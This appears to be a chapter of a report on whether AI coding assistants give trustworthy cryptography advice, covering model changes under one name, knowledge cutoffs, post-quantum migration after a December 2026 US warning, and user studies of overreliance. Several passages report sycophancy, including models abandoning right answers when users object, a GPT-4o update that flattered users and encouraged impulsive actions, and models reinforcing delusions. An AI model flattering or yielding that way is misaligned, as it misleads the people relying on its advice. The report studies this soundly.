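|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 42.6 |
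| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 67.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.7 |

In these three models, sycophancy was present before the stage of training that adjusts a model towards answers people prefer, and in two of them it was weaker in the finished model. Researchers have usually blamed that stage for sycophancy, because people often prefer agreement. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers need to address sycophancy throughout training, starting with the choice of training data. The models are far smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, so their rates are a poor estimate for those products. No rates were found for current commercial models on questions about cryptography.

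### Why confirmation is a poor check

Whether a confirmation means anything depends on how much more readily the model gives up wrong answers than right ones. Suppose a model has answered 100 questions, 70 of them correctly, and the user objects to every answer. The table compares two invented models:

| Right answers it abandons | Wrong answers it abandons | Right answers it stands by | Wrong answers it stands by | Share of confirmed answers that are right |
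|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 42 | 18 | 70% |
| 20% | 60% | 56 | 12 | 82% |

With the model in the top row, a confirmed answer is right 70% of the time, the same as before the objection, so the user learns nothing from the confirmation. With the other model, a confirmed answer is more likely to be right than it was before the objection, but the model also abandons 14 right answers. The user doesn't know which of these models is more like the one he is using.

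When a model is asked to confirm its own answer, the confirmation depends on the same training as the answer. If a mistake is common in the code the model was trained on, such as encrypting data in ECB mode, its reply may justify the mistake.

A more specific question might work better. Models can often spot an invented package name when asked neutrally whether the package exists. It also helps if users leave out their own opinion. In SycEval, models agreed with the user more often when the opinion was in the original question than when it came afterwards as an objection. If that holds for cryptography, a developer who writes "I was going to use ECB" before asking which mode to choose is more likely to get bad advice.

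### A different model under the same name

The company behind a product such as ChatGPT can replace the underlying model without changing the product's name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) gave the first well-known measurements of how answers change as a result, comparing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, while GPT-3.5's improved a great deal.

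The study led to a dispute over whether GPT-4 had lost ability or only changed how it responded. On a test with equal numbers of prime and composite numbers, a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%, so a score of 51% may reflect a new default answer rather than worse mathematics. Both models also made more formatting mistakes in code in June. Extra characters around a program can stop it from running even if the program itself is as good as before. This hardly matters to a user who copies the code by hand, but software that passes the answer straight to another program may fail. Chen and colleagues linked many of the changes to a decline in how well GPT-4 followed instructions.

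Random variation is unlikely to explain the drop on prime numbers. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that Chen and colleagues also asked the same version twice, and its answers differed only 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. Kaplan recommends starting any such study with this comparison, because without it nobody can tell how much of a difference is due to chance.

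On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model "noticeably more sycophantic", according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The change became public because users noticed it, and on 28 April OpenAI began to withdraw the update and return users to an earlier version. OpenAI had explained in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that the update included changes meant to improve the model's default personality. The problems OpenAI described concerned tone and emotion, but a model that is more eager to please is probably also a worse judge of a developer's plan. The model kept the name GPT-4o throughout, and Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, noted that ChatGPT's GPT-4o had already had five major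 updates since its launch.

In a later case, a model's behaviour appears to have improved instead. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how ChatGPT models respond to a simulated user with delusions or conspiracy theories. They used `gpt-5-chat-latest`, a name that OpenAI can reassign to newer versions of the model, and compared their results from October 2025 with another team's from August. In August, harmful behaviour such as reinforcing a delusion had been about ten times as common as helpful behaviour such as objecting. In October, helpful behaviour was more common by a similar margin. GPT-4o's results on the same 14 conversations hardly changed between the two months, which suggests that the test was stable and GPT-5 had changed. The conversations were not about software, so the size of the change is weak evidence about technical advice.

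Claude Code's technical choices differed between separately named models. For running background jobs in a Python project, Sonnet 4.5 chose the established tool Celery every time, while Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 never did. Amplifying compared Fable 5 with the pooled results of those three models and found that the most common choice differed in 6 of 19 categories.

### Snapshots, release notes and retirement notices

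Programmers who use a model through its API can often request a snapshot, a fixed version with a date in its name, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. OpenAI should not replace the model behind that name. But a snapshot doesn't reproduce what people see in ChatGPT, because ChatGPT adds its own instructions and filters. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o showed almost twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, although OpenAI describes the two models as the same or nearly the same.

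Snapshots also have an end date. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, at least three months for specialized versions such as those made for chat, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. It announced on 11 June 2026 that GPT-5 would shut down on 11 December. ChatGPT users lose models sooner. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 left ChatGPT's menu on 13 February 2026, according to *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026* (2026). Programmers could still use them, and OpenAI's list gives January 2027 as the end date for their remaining snapshots.

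A retirement notice gives a shutdown date and a recommended replacement, but the replacement can change before that date. In *Clarification needed*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, a reply quotes the notice for GPT-5 with GPT-5.5 as the replacement. By November, the official list named `gpt-6.1-sol` instead. A developer started the discussion because they could not tell whether the undated name `gpt-5-mini` would keep working after its dated snapshot was shut down, and if so, which model it would then refer to. The November list gives both names the same shutdown date.

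Release notes cover new models and features. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Changelog* listed a model for security research, two for generating images, and a feature for making phone calls. Neither release notes nor retirement notices list which recommendations have changed, and a company could hardly compile such a list for every question users might ask. OpenAI advises developers to run typical requests on both models and compare the outputs. The clinic's developer could do that for his encryption question, but if their answers differed, he wouldn't know which to believe.

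### One question, two months, two libraries

The numbers in this illustrative case are invented. In September a small team asks a model through its API which Python library to use for encrypting records, and the model recommends `cryptography`. In November a colleague asks again and gets PyNaCl. The team's records show that the two questions were worded slightly differently and went to different model snapshots, both still available. The team asks each wording 20 times, in a new conversation each time and without any project files.

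| Snapshot | Wording | `cryptography` | PyNaCl |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | September | 14 | 6 |
| September | September, second batch | 13 | 7 |
| September | November | 12 | 8 |
| November | September | 5 | 15 |

The top two rows are Kaplan's comparison of a model with itself. They show that the September model recommended PyNaCl about a third of the time, so two single answers could easily have differed by chance. With the snapshot fixed, the November wording made no clear difference, and the team can rule out a large effect of wording but not a small one. With the wording fixed, changing the snapshot reduced the count from 14 to 5. If both snapshots recommended the libraries at the same rates, a gap that large would appear in only about one comparison in 100. The team can conclude that the newer model favours PyNaCl, but it still can't say whether this preference or chance produced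 the answer its colleague received.

Setting the temperature to 0 would have removed most of the randomness, but it would also have hidden the split in the September model's answers. The team also has to keep other settings the same, including how much the model reasons before it answers. Kaplan trained a model on harmful advice and found that its answers barely changed when it could reason first. When he turned reasoning off, they changed steadily with the amount of harmful training.

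In ChatGPT, the team could have run almost none of these tests. It could have repeated the question but not gone back to the September model. If the product had kept a memory of earlier conversations, the team could not easily have excluded their effect.

None of the tests shows which library is better, and the change may well be an improvement. GPT-5.5 wrote unsafe Java programs less often than GPT-4, so a team that had kept GPT-4 for stable answers would also have kept its higher error rate. A newer model's training data may include reports of a flaw discovered after the older model was trained. But the newer model may also recommend a library only because programmers have written more about it lately. The November answer gives neither reason, and the model that wrote it had no record of the September conversation, so the team can't tell whether to replace the library it has installed.

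## Recommendations overtaken by new discoveries and standards

Sometimes a newer model gives different advice because the facts have changed. In cryptography, a standards body may replace an algorithm, usually after years of notice, or someone may find a faster attack, sometimes without warning.

### What a knowledge cutoff leaves out

A model's training text ends at its knowledge cutoff. The company then trains and tests the model for some months and offers it for perhaps a year or more, so users often get information that is one or two years old. For example, NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024 (CipherWatch, *NSA's January 2027 PQC Deadline Is Nine Months Away*, 2026). A model with a June 2024 cutoff cannot have learned about them in training.

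A model's effective knowledge cutoff can be earlier than its stated one. *Dated Data* (Cheng et al., 2024) tested open models of the time on monthly versions of Wikipedia articles to find which month's version each model predicted best. For several models, that month was well before the stated cutoff. One reason is that a new collection of web pages contains many pages written years earlier. Another is that deduplication software misses copies that differ slightly, so old versions accumulate.

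As with deprecated functions, old advice outnumbers new advice. Suppose 10,000 pages recommend an older method of key exchange, 500 recommend its replacement, and a model repeats each in proportion. It would then suggest the replacement 4.8% of the time, and at a temperature of 0 it never would. In practice, companies can give some sources more weight in training, and mentioning the year in a question may bring out newer material. But few of the old pages carry a warning that they are out of date, because their authors had no reason to return to them.

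An outdated name can be a sign that advice is old. ML-KEM, the new standard for key exchange, was previously called CRYSTALS-Kyber (US National Security Agency, 2024). The final version differs slightly from the draft, so a program that uses the draft cannot complete a key exchange with one that uses the standard. A model's advice to install a Kyber library probably comes from text written before August 2024.

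### What web search repairs

A model that can search the web can find a standard published after its cutoff. Added documents helped GPT-5.5 in the Java tests, but the search program ran for every task in those tests. In ordinary use, the model often has to decide whether to search, and a question like "which key exchange should I use?" doesn't indicate that the answer depends on the date. A model that is confident in an outdated answer also has little reason to look for a newer one.

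The user can make that decision unnecessary by asking for a search of current NIST guidance and the date of each source. The clinic's developer could do this without knowing any cryptography, but only if he suspects the answer may have changed.

### Why public-key advice can expire

The clinic encrypts its stored records with one secret key that stays on its server. But a patient's phone and the clinic's website have to agree on a key while strangers may be listening. Public-key cryptography lets them do this through key exchange. It also provides signatures, which let the website prove that it belongs to the clinic.

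An early form of key exchange, Diffie-Hellman, works as follows. Both sides know the public numbers 5 and 23. The phone picks a secret number, 7, and sends 5⁷ mod 23 = 17. The website picks 3 and sends 5³ mod 23 = 10. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret:

10⁷ mod 23 = 14

17³ mod 23 = 14

Both now have the number 14, which neither of them sent. An eavesdropper who saw 5, 23, 17 and 10 must work out which power of 5 gives 17. That takes at most 22 attempts here, but real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, and nobody has published a fast enough method for ordinary computers. Elliptic-curve cryptography replaces the powers with steps between points on a curve. The known attacks on it are slower, so shorter keys are enough. RSA relies on a different problem, which is finding two large prime numbers from their product alone.

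Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, and Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, calls their difficulty an open question. A fast method for solving one of them would expose every system that relies on it, even if the system's code hadn't changed. Such a method has existed for quantum computers since the 1990s, but nobody has yet built a quantum computer large enough to use it. Post-quantum algorithms rely on other problems. ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

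Key exchange is more urgent than signatures because an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it years later. A forged signature, by contrast, mostly helps an attacker who can produce it while people still trust that kind of signature. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years until the service switches algorithms, and z the years until an attack works. Some recorded traffic is at risk if

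x + y > z

If patient data must stay secret for 20 years and the clinic takes two years to switch, an attack that arrives in 15 years will come too soon.

### One question at four dates

The table's choices of key exchange and signature are reasonable for a new, ordinary web service. X25519, P-256 and Ed25519 all use 256-bit elliptic curves, and P-384 uses a larger one.

| Date of the question | Key exchange | Signature | Reason |
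|---|---|---|---|
| Before August 2024 | X25519 or P-256 | Ed25519, P-256 or RSA | NIST has no finished post-quantum standard |
| From August 2024 | ML-KEM combined with X25519 | As before, or ML-DSA where both sides support it | NIST publishes ML-KEM and ML-DSA |
| From June 2026 | The same | The same, with a dated plan for moving to ML-DSA | A US order sets deadlines for federal agencies |
| December 2026 | The same, without delay | ML-DSA where possible, otherwise P-384 or RSA of at least 3,072 bits for now | US agencies warn of new discoveries |

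In a hybrid key exchange, both sides derive their shared key from two algorithms, so an attacker has to break both. If one algorithm fails, the connection's security depends entirely on the other.

Many people already use post-quantum encryption without having asked for advice. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*, it protects 73% of people's browser connections to Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of web traffic. Only 18% of origin servers, which host the websites behind Cloudflare, support it. Adoption of post-quantum signatures lags behind that of encryption, and Cloudflare has kept conventional certificates for compatibility.

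A model searching for the US deadlines would find conflicting reports. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that the June order moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that agencies still have until 2035 to finish but must move their most important systems by 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for signatures. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, supports the 2030 and 2031 dates for high-value assets and doesn't mention 2035. The confusion may come from a White House memo, *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), which tells agencies to reduce as much of the risk as feasible by the end of 2030.

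None of these dates binds a small clinic. Even within the US government, the rules differ by type of system. The NSA requires new purchases for national security systems, such as military and intelligence networks, to use its approved quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants large organisations to have a plan for the transition by 2028 and finish it by 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

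### Anthropic's papers of 30 November

In November 2026 people on social media spread rumours that an AI company had broken RSA. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* describes how the rumours grew after Elon Musk replied to one of them, saying he had heard the same from several people. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers based on work by an internal research version of Claude, and none of them broke RSA.

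In *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, Martin (2026) reports that one paper describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, while results in the other three support the security of lattice-based encryption. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of cryptographers that saw the results before publication, found no new attack for ordinary computers on widely used lattice-based cryptography. It estimated that the quantum attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against the standards' lowest security levels. That is far slower than trying every possible value of the 256-bit key ML-KEM produces, which would take at most 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

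The panel called its statement an initial assessment. It expects researchers to make the attack more efficient, but whether the attack could ever threaten the standards is an open question. No outside mathematician had checked the proofs by then. A computer had verified them against formal statements of the results, but only AI models had compared those statements with the papers.

Anthropic said the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, which both standards use. A developer who read only that might decide to stay with RSA or elliptic curves. The panel advised organisations to keep migrating, to use the highest security level their systems support, and to combine schemes based on different mathematics. Panel member Daniele Micciancio pointed out that companies that stopped migrating would still be using methods such as RSA, which a quantum computer could break with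 far fewer resources.

### The warning of 2 December

Two days later the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber office said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The NSA published separate advice for national security systems. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle then backed a faster move to the post-quantum standards.

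| Who | Assessment or advice |
|---|---|
| NSA, in its press release | The discoveries, alongside quantum computing, present a "significant threat" |
| The three US agencies together | The advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" |
| UK cybersecurity officials | There is "no immediate threat" |
| The eight companies | Organisations should speed up their migration "as soon as possible" |
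| Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive | "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" |

The two American assessments are worded differently but compatible. The NSA was counting future quantum computers as well as the discoveries, and a threat can be significant without being immediate. The joint statement rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread, so the threat could still be narrow or some way off. The British wording, from a Register article that Tsai quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), is more reassuring, although the same officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery.

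*Tech giants join U.S. in urgent encryption warning* (Sabin and Olson, 2026) reports that Prince was replying to someone who had asked what administrators should treat as affected. "Assume" was planning advice, and he did not say that either method was broken. The NSA suggested that 3,072-bit RSA might serve as a stopgap in systems that cannot yet change. The agency probably would not have done so if it knew of a practical attack on RSA at every key size, but this is an inference and does not extend to smaller keys.

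Prince's account changed within a day. On 1 December he told Nolan (2026), in an interview for *‘This isn’t over’*, that anything that would compromise modern encryption was "notably absent" from the breakthroughs AI companies had announced. On 2 December he wrote that Cloudflare had been briefed on something and that it was "a big deal". A model that searched on 1 December would have given an answer that looked far too reassuring the next day.

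### Not approved, weakened or broken

The NSA told operators of national security systems to find and remove several unapproved cryptographic methods. Matishak and Martin note that some of these are widely used to secure websites, sign software and run cryptocurrencies. For TLS, the agency wants weaker elliptic-curve and Diffie-Hellman options removed, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. The NSA did not claim that anyone had broken or weakened these methods.

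A method can be safe even if the NSA does not approve it. The NSA requires AES with 256-bit keys and ML-KEM-1024, the largest version of ML-KEM. AES with 128-bit keys and the mid-sized ML-KEM-768 therefore do not qualify, although NIST has standardized both and no practical attack on either is publicly known. If a model tells the clinic's developer that the NSA does not approve ML-KEM-768, the statement is true, but he could easily take it to mean that the algorithm is insecure.

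Two engineers drew different conclusions from the NSA's list. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, while RSA and P-384 might do as a temporary solution. Hurst is less confident because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA of at least 3,072 bits, so the agency would have listed them with or without a new attack. His objection weakens Valsorda's inference but doesn't show that 256-bit curves are safe, and Hurst says the public wording cannot settle the matter.

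News reports can blur such distinctions further. Hindustan Times raised the possibility that AI could undermine "256-bit encryption standards", but the concern was about 256-bit elliptic curves. AES-256 has a key of the same length but works completely differently, and it remains on the NSA's approved list. A model that relied on that article might tell the clinic's developer to replace AES-256, which would not help and could introduce new mistakes.

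### What remains undisclosed

As of 3 December 2026, the agencies and companies had not published the discovery or said which algorithms it affects, how much weaker those algorithms are, or which companies found it. A US official said it was not the work Anthropic had published, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'* reports that Prince also called the two unrelated. However, Infosecurity Magazine linked the NSA's warning to Anthropic's research, so a model could find support for either account.

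In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, the cryptographer Eamonn Postlethwaite gives three possible explanations for the news. Somebody may have found a new attack on RSA, Diffie-Hellman or elliptic curves, which would be fairly serious if it ran efficiently on ordinary computers. Or they may have found a quantum attack that needs a smaller or less reliable quantum computer, or a better way to correct quantum computers' errors. Postlethwaite adds that no public evidence makes any of these more plausible than the others.

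Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) also said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. This is only mildly reassuring, because companies would probably keep such evidence secret at first, as Prince had said the day before the warning.

### Making algorithms replaceable

Crypto-agility is the ability to replace a cryptographic algorithm without rebuilding the system that uses it. NIST published *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, 2025) in December 2025, and the NSA asks for crypto-agility in its new checklist. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NSA wants systems to have enough processing power and memory to accept future algorithm updates. Algorithms are harder to replace in equipment than in a website, because a device may check its own software with an algorithm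 built into its hardware.

For the clinic's database, a label stored with each record would help:

```python
record = {
    "scheme": "aes-256-gcm",
    "key_id": 3,
    "nonce": nonce,
    "ciphertext": ciphertext,
}
```

If each encrypted record has a label identifying its encryption method, the program can still decrypt old records correctly after the developer changes the algorithm, and encrypt them again with the new one. Without the label, the program has no reliable way to determine which method applies. A request to encrypt a record doesn't require a label, so a model may omit it, and the program will work just as well until the algorithm has to change.

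For the website, the developer should mostly leave the choice of key-exchange methods to the server software's defaults. If a model writes a list of permitted curves into the server's configuration, that list overrides the defaults, so a later update that adds ML-KEM may have no effect. The server also needs TLS 1.3, because the hybrid methods are specified only for that version.

Replacing an old method does not protect traffic that an attacker has already recorded, and if a server keeps accepting the old method, an attacker may be able to make a connection use it. The NSA therefore warned against leaving old settings on after an upgrade. Cloudflare began its own preparations in 2019 and expected them to take until 2029. After the warning, Cloudflare (2026) moved that target up to 2027.

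### What a careful answer could say

Suppose the clinic's developer had asked on 3 December whether his website's encryption was still safe. An honest answer could have been fairly short:

> As of 3 December 2026, US agencies say AI companies have found something that affects some encryption now in use, but that it is not an immediate and widespread threat. They have not said which algorithms are affected. Nobody has publicly shown that RSA or elliptic curves are broken. The recommended steps are to update your web server, turn on TLS 1.3, and use ML-KEM combined with X25519 for key exchange. It makes sense to keep your current certificate until your provider offers a post-quantum one that browsers accept. None of this is a reason to replace AES-256 in your database. It is worth checking NIST's guidance again in a month.

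This answer can leave open whether Valsorda or Hurst is right, because moving to ML-KEM makes sense under all three of Postlethwaite's explanations. It also gives the developer a definite step to take rather than a general warning about uncertainty. The advice about the certificate is the least certain part. A longer answer would add that, if Valsorda is right about 256-bit curves, a clinic whose certificate uses P-256 might do better to switch to one that uses P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA.

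If the developer copies the answer and its date into the project's notes, whoever takes over the booking system in 2028 will at least be able to see how old the advice is.

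## How developers decide whether to trust an answer

A dated note shows later developers how old a recommendation is, but the developer who first receives the recommendation has to decide whether to follow it. That developer can err by accepting a model's answer when it is wrong (overreliance) or rejecting it when it is right (underreliance).

### Less trust can mean more mistakes

Suppose a model gives 100 answers about encryption, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The table compares three invented developers.

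| Developer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | Right answers rejected (underreliance) | Mistakes in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 90% of everything | 72 | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| Accepts 50% of everything | 40 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones | 72 | 6 | 8 | 14 |

The second developer trusts the model less than the first but makes nearly twice as many mistakes. He has reduced overreliance, but only by rejecting answers indiscriminately. The third accepts more answers than the second and makes the fewest mistakes of the three, because he can recognize some of the wrong answers.

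The totals count both mistakes equally, but in cryptography they are seldom equally serious. If accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the second developer does better than the first. But he still needs encryption for his program, and his other sources may be no better. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research that found code copied from Stack Overflow in 15.4% of Android apps, and 97.9% of those apps had vulnerabilities.

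### When a check is worth the effort

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) gives one account, drawn from behavioural economics, of how people decide. In this account, people compare the benefit of engaging with a task against the effort it takes. If engaging seems worthwhile, they do the task themselves or verify the AI's answer. Otherwise they accept the answer.

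The benefit of a check can be written as

p × d × L

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the share of errors that the check would find, and L is the loss if an error gets through. Checking pays when this product exceeds the cost of the check. In the following invented example, p is 0.2 and L is 10,000 dollars.

| Who checks | Share of errors found | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|
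| Developer who doesn't know what a nonce is | 5% | 0.2 × 0.05 × 10,000 = $100 |
| Developer who knows the library well | 80% | 0.2 × 0.80 × 10,000 = $1,600 |

If reading through the code takes two hours and an hour costs $75, the check costs $150. It is worthwhile for an expert who would gain more than $150 from it, but not for a novice who would gain only $100. A user without expertise may therefore have sound reasons to skip the check, even when told to "always review the code."

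Learning the rule about nonces would be a better use of his time. If an afternoon of study costs $300 and raises his detection rate from 5% to 80%, he gains $1,500 on this one decision. But he would have to know that there is something to learn. He also has to rely on his own estimate of p, the chance of an error, and once the model has answered confidently and his test has passed, he may put it at 1% when it is really 20%. Even a check that finds 80% of errors then seems to be worth only $80.

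The loss may also fall on somebody else. If the clinic's records leak, the patients bear most of the harm. A developer who expects to bear a tenth of the harm would value the expert's check at $160 rather than $1,600, and might reasonably skip the check on a busy day.

The account also suggests why explanations often fail to reduce overreliance. An explanation helps only if it makes the answer easier to check. If verifying the explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, the user has no more reason to engage than before. A paragraph on the merits of AES-GCM doesn't make it easier for the clinic's developer to find the fixed nonce. If the model suggested encrypting the same record twice and comparing the results, he could find it in a minute.

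### Encryption and signing with an early assistant

Perry and colleagues tested developers' decisions in 2022. They recruited 47 people, 85% of them students and the rest professional programmers, and gave them two hours for six short tasks. They randomly chose 33 participants to have access to an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code (the company now uses the name for a coding agent). The other 14 had no assistant, but everyone could search the web. The researchers dropped one task because its wording was too vague.

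One task was to write functions that encrypt and decrypt a text with a given key, and another was to sign a message using elliptic-curve cryptography. The numbers of people below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Task and group | Secure | Partly secure | Insecure | Unusable or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, with assistant | 7 | 5 | 17 | 4 |
| Encryption, without | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
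| Signing, with assistant | 1 | 20 | 0 | 12 |
| Signing, without | 3 | 9 | 0 | 2 |

For encryption, "partly secure" mostly meant that the code lacked a tamper check, and "insecure" meant that it used an unsafe mode or library, or a trivial cipher such as one that swaps letters. Just over half of the participants with the assistant wrote insecure encryption, compared with one in seven of those without it. In the signing task, the usual flaw was a poor source of random numbers, which came from the library the assistant had picked. The library's documentation often warned about this, but someone who copies code from an assistant has little reason to read it.

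People with the assistant also wrote secure code less often on a task about restricting access to files (12%, against 29% of those without it) and on one about adding an entry to a database (36% against 50%). The two groups showed no clear difference on the fifth task, which had to be written in C.

The evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. After Perry and colleagues adjusted for people's training and experience, the difference on the encryption task had a p-value of 0.018, meaning that a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the assistant had no effect. But testing several tasks makes a chance finding more likely, so the paper's correction required a value below 0.01. For all five tasks together, the p-value was 0.056, just above the customary limit of 0.05. The paper's figures for the database task are also inconsistent. In the text, 7% of the people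 without the assistant wrote code open to a common attack, but the results table implies 21%. If 21% is right, the difference from the assistant group's 36% could easily be due to chance.

Individual cases show how participants came to accept bad code. One received a signing function with a missing import, fixed it after seeing the error message, wrote some tests that passed, and submitted an insecure answer. Another received encryption code that used a mode that detects tampering but never returned the tag needed for the check. The participant concluded that the tag was unnecessary. A third couldn't remember a rule about keys and wrote, "I'll trust my AI for now". A fourth trusted the assistant because it used library functions, which is generally a sensible rule but doesn't protect against code that misuses a library.

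### Belief in one's own code

On every task, people with the assistant rated the security of their own answers higher, on average, than people without it. Among those who wrote insecure encryption, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without. The 2.0 comes from only two people, though the comparison is often taken as proof of false confidence.

Participants who solved a task securely tended to trust the assistant less than those who did not. In the file task, the secure group rated their trust at 1.5 and the insecure group at 4.0. A similar gap in the signing task depends on the one person who signed securely with the assistant. Distrust may have led people to look more closely, or people who already knew about file security may have recognized the assistant's mistakes and lost trust as a result. The study does not establish which explanation is right. The difference matters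 because a warning can make people suspicious without teaching them about file security.

Perry and colleagues also recorded how often participants copied the assistant's outputs into their programs. In the encryption task, participants with security experience copied 9.2% of outputs, and those without it copied 22.4%. In the signing task, the rates were 16.7% and 15.0%, so security experience did not always make people more selective. Of the participants' secure answers, 87% differed substantially from anything the assistant had written.

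### A shopping list in C

A second experiment from 2022, reported in *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues), found a much smaller effect. Fifty-eight students wrote parts of a program that stores a shopping list, and a random half could accept suggestions from another Codex model as they typed. The assisted group's rate of critical security bugs was at most 10% higher than the other group's, and the true difference may have been smaller or zero. Of the bugs in the assisted group's programs, 63% were in code the students had written themselves and 36% in suggestions they had accepted.

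The two results are compatible. Writing a linked list (a chain of entries, each pointing to the next) requires no cryptography or choice of library. The typical flaw is a memory error, which sometimes crashes the program, so ordinary testing may reveal it. Perry and colleagues' C task also involved memory and also showed no clear difference.

Sandoval's students also had two weeks, 12 ready-made tests and earlier experience with C. In Perry's study, people spent 11 to 14 minutes on most tasks and wrote their own tests. By the cost-benefit account, Sandoval's students had more reason to check answers because their checks were easier and better. Model quality is unlikely to explain the difference, because Sandoval and colleagues used the weaker model.

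They conclude in their summary that language models introduce no new security risks, which goes further than their result. The experiment had no cryptographic tasks, so it cannot show this for encryption. Also, only 58 of the 105 people who signed up completed any code, and nobody knows how the others would have done.

### Professionals with GitHub Copilot

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, who had measured GPT-4's Java errors in 2023, later ran an experiment with developers, *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026). They hired 44 professionals through a freelancing website. Each did one task with GitHub Copilot, an assistant built into the code editor, and a different task without any AI. Copilot ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The researchers told all the developers that their code would be judged on security as well as function.

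In the first task, a program had to open a secure TLS connection to a server. In the second, it had to count the unread messages in a user's Gmail account using OAuth, which lets the user grant access without revealing their password. For each task, 22 people had Copilot and 22 did not.

| | With Copilot | Without |
|---|---|---|
| **TLS connection** | | |
| Program worked | 22 | 22 |
| Average time | 14 minutes | 26 minutes |
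| Outdated or unspecified TLS version | 18 | 19 |
| Accepted any certificate | 1 | 2 |
| Failed to check the server's name | 22 | 22 |
| Developer believed it was secure | 14 | 17 |
| **Gmail access** | | |
| Program worked | 20 | 10 |
| Average time | 23 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Developer believed it was secure | 17 | 14 |

Copilot saved a lot of time and doubled the number of working Gmail programs, so a developer who refused to use it out of caution would have missed those gains. But it made almost no difference to security. None of the programs the team examined was fully secure, with or without Copilot. If a program doesn't check the server's name, for instance, an attacker with a genuine certificate for one website can impersonate another.

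Because nobody wrote a fully secure program, the study could not have detected whether Copilot raised or lowered the share of such programs. The study also used a strict standard. It counted leaving the TLS version unspecified as a mistake because the default might be insecure, depending on the version of Java.

The last row for each task shows how many people agreed or strongly agreed that they had worked securely. Over both tasks, the total was 31 of 44 with Copilot and 31 of 44 without it, so this newer study did not reproduce Perry's finding that an assistant makes people more confident. Only three people with Copilot said that their code was insecure, compared with eight without it, but Mousavi and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of Copilot on these ratings. Developers misjudged their security code with or without AI, which suggests that much of the false confidence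 comes from seeing the program work.

They also rarely asked about security. Seven people mentioned security in their requests to Copilot, but five of them had copied the wording from the task description. The two who raised the subject themselves rated their knowledge of security highly.

### Warnings that a developer can act on

Those two developers' actions suggest when a caveat in an answer helps. One told Copilot to act as a security expert and write the TLS connection. Copilot's first program accepted any certificate, but the reply included a warning to replace that part before using the program for real. The developer asked Copilot to check its work, and it corrected the flaw.

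The other developer asked for a security review of a finished Gmail program. Copilot recommended, among other things, storing the login credentials in encrypted form. The developer read the advice and left the program unchanged.

The difference may be the effort required. The first developer only had to send one more message, whereas the second would have had to redesign how a working program stored its data. Two people are too few to establish a pattern, but their behaviour fits the cost-benefit account and suggests that a warning is more useful if the model also offers to make the change.

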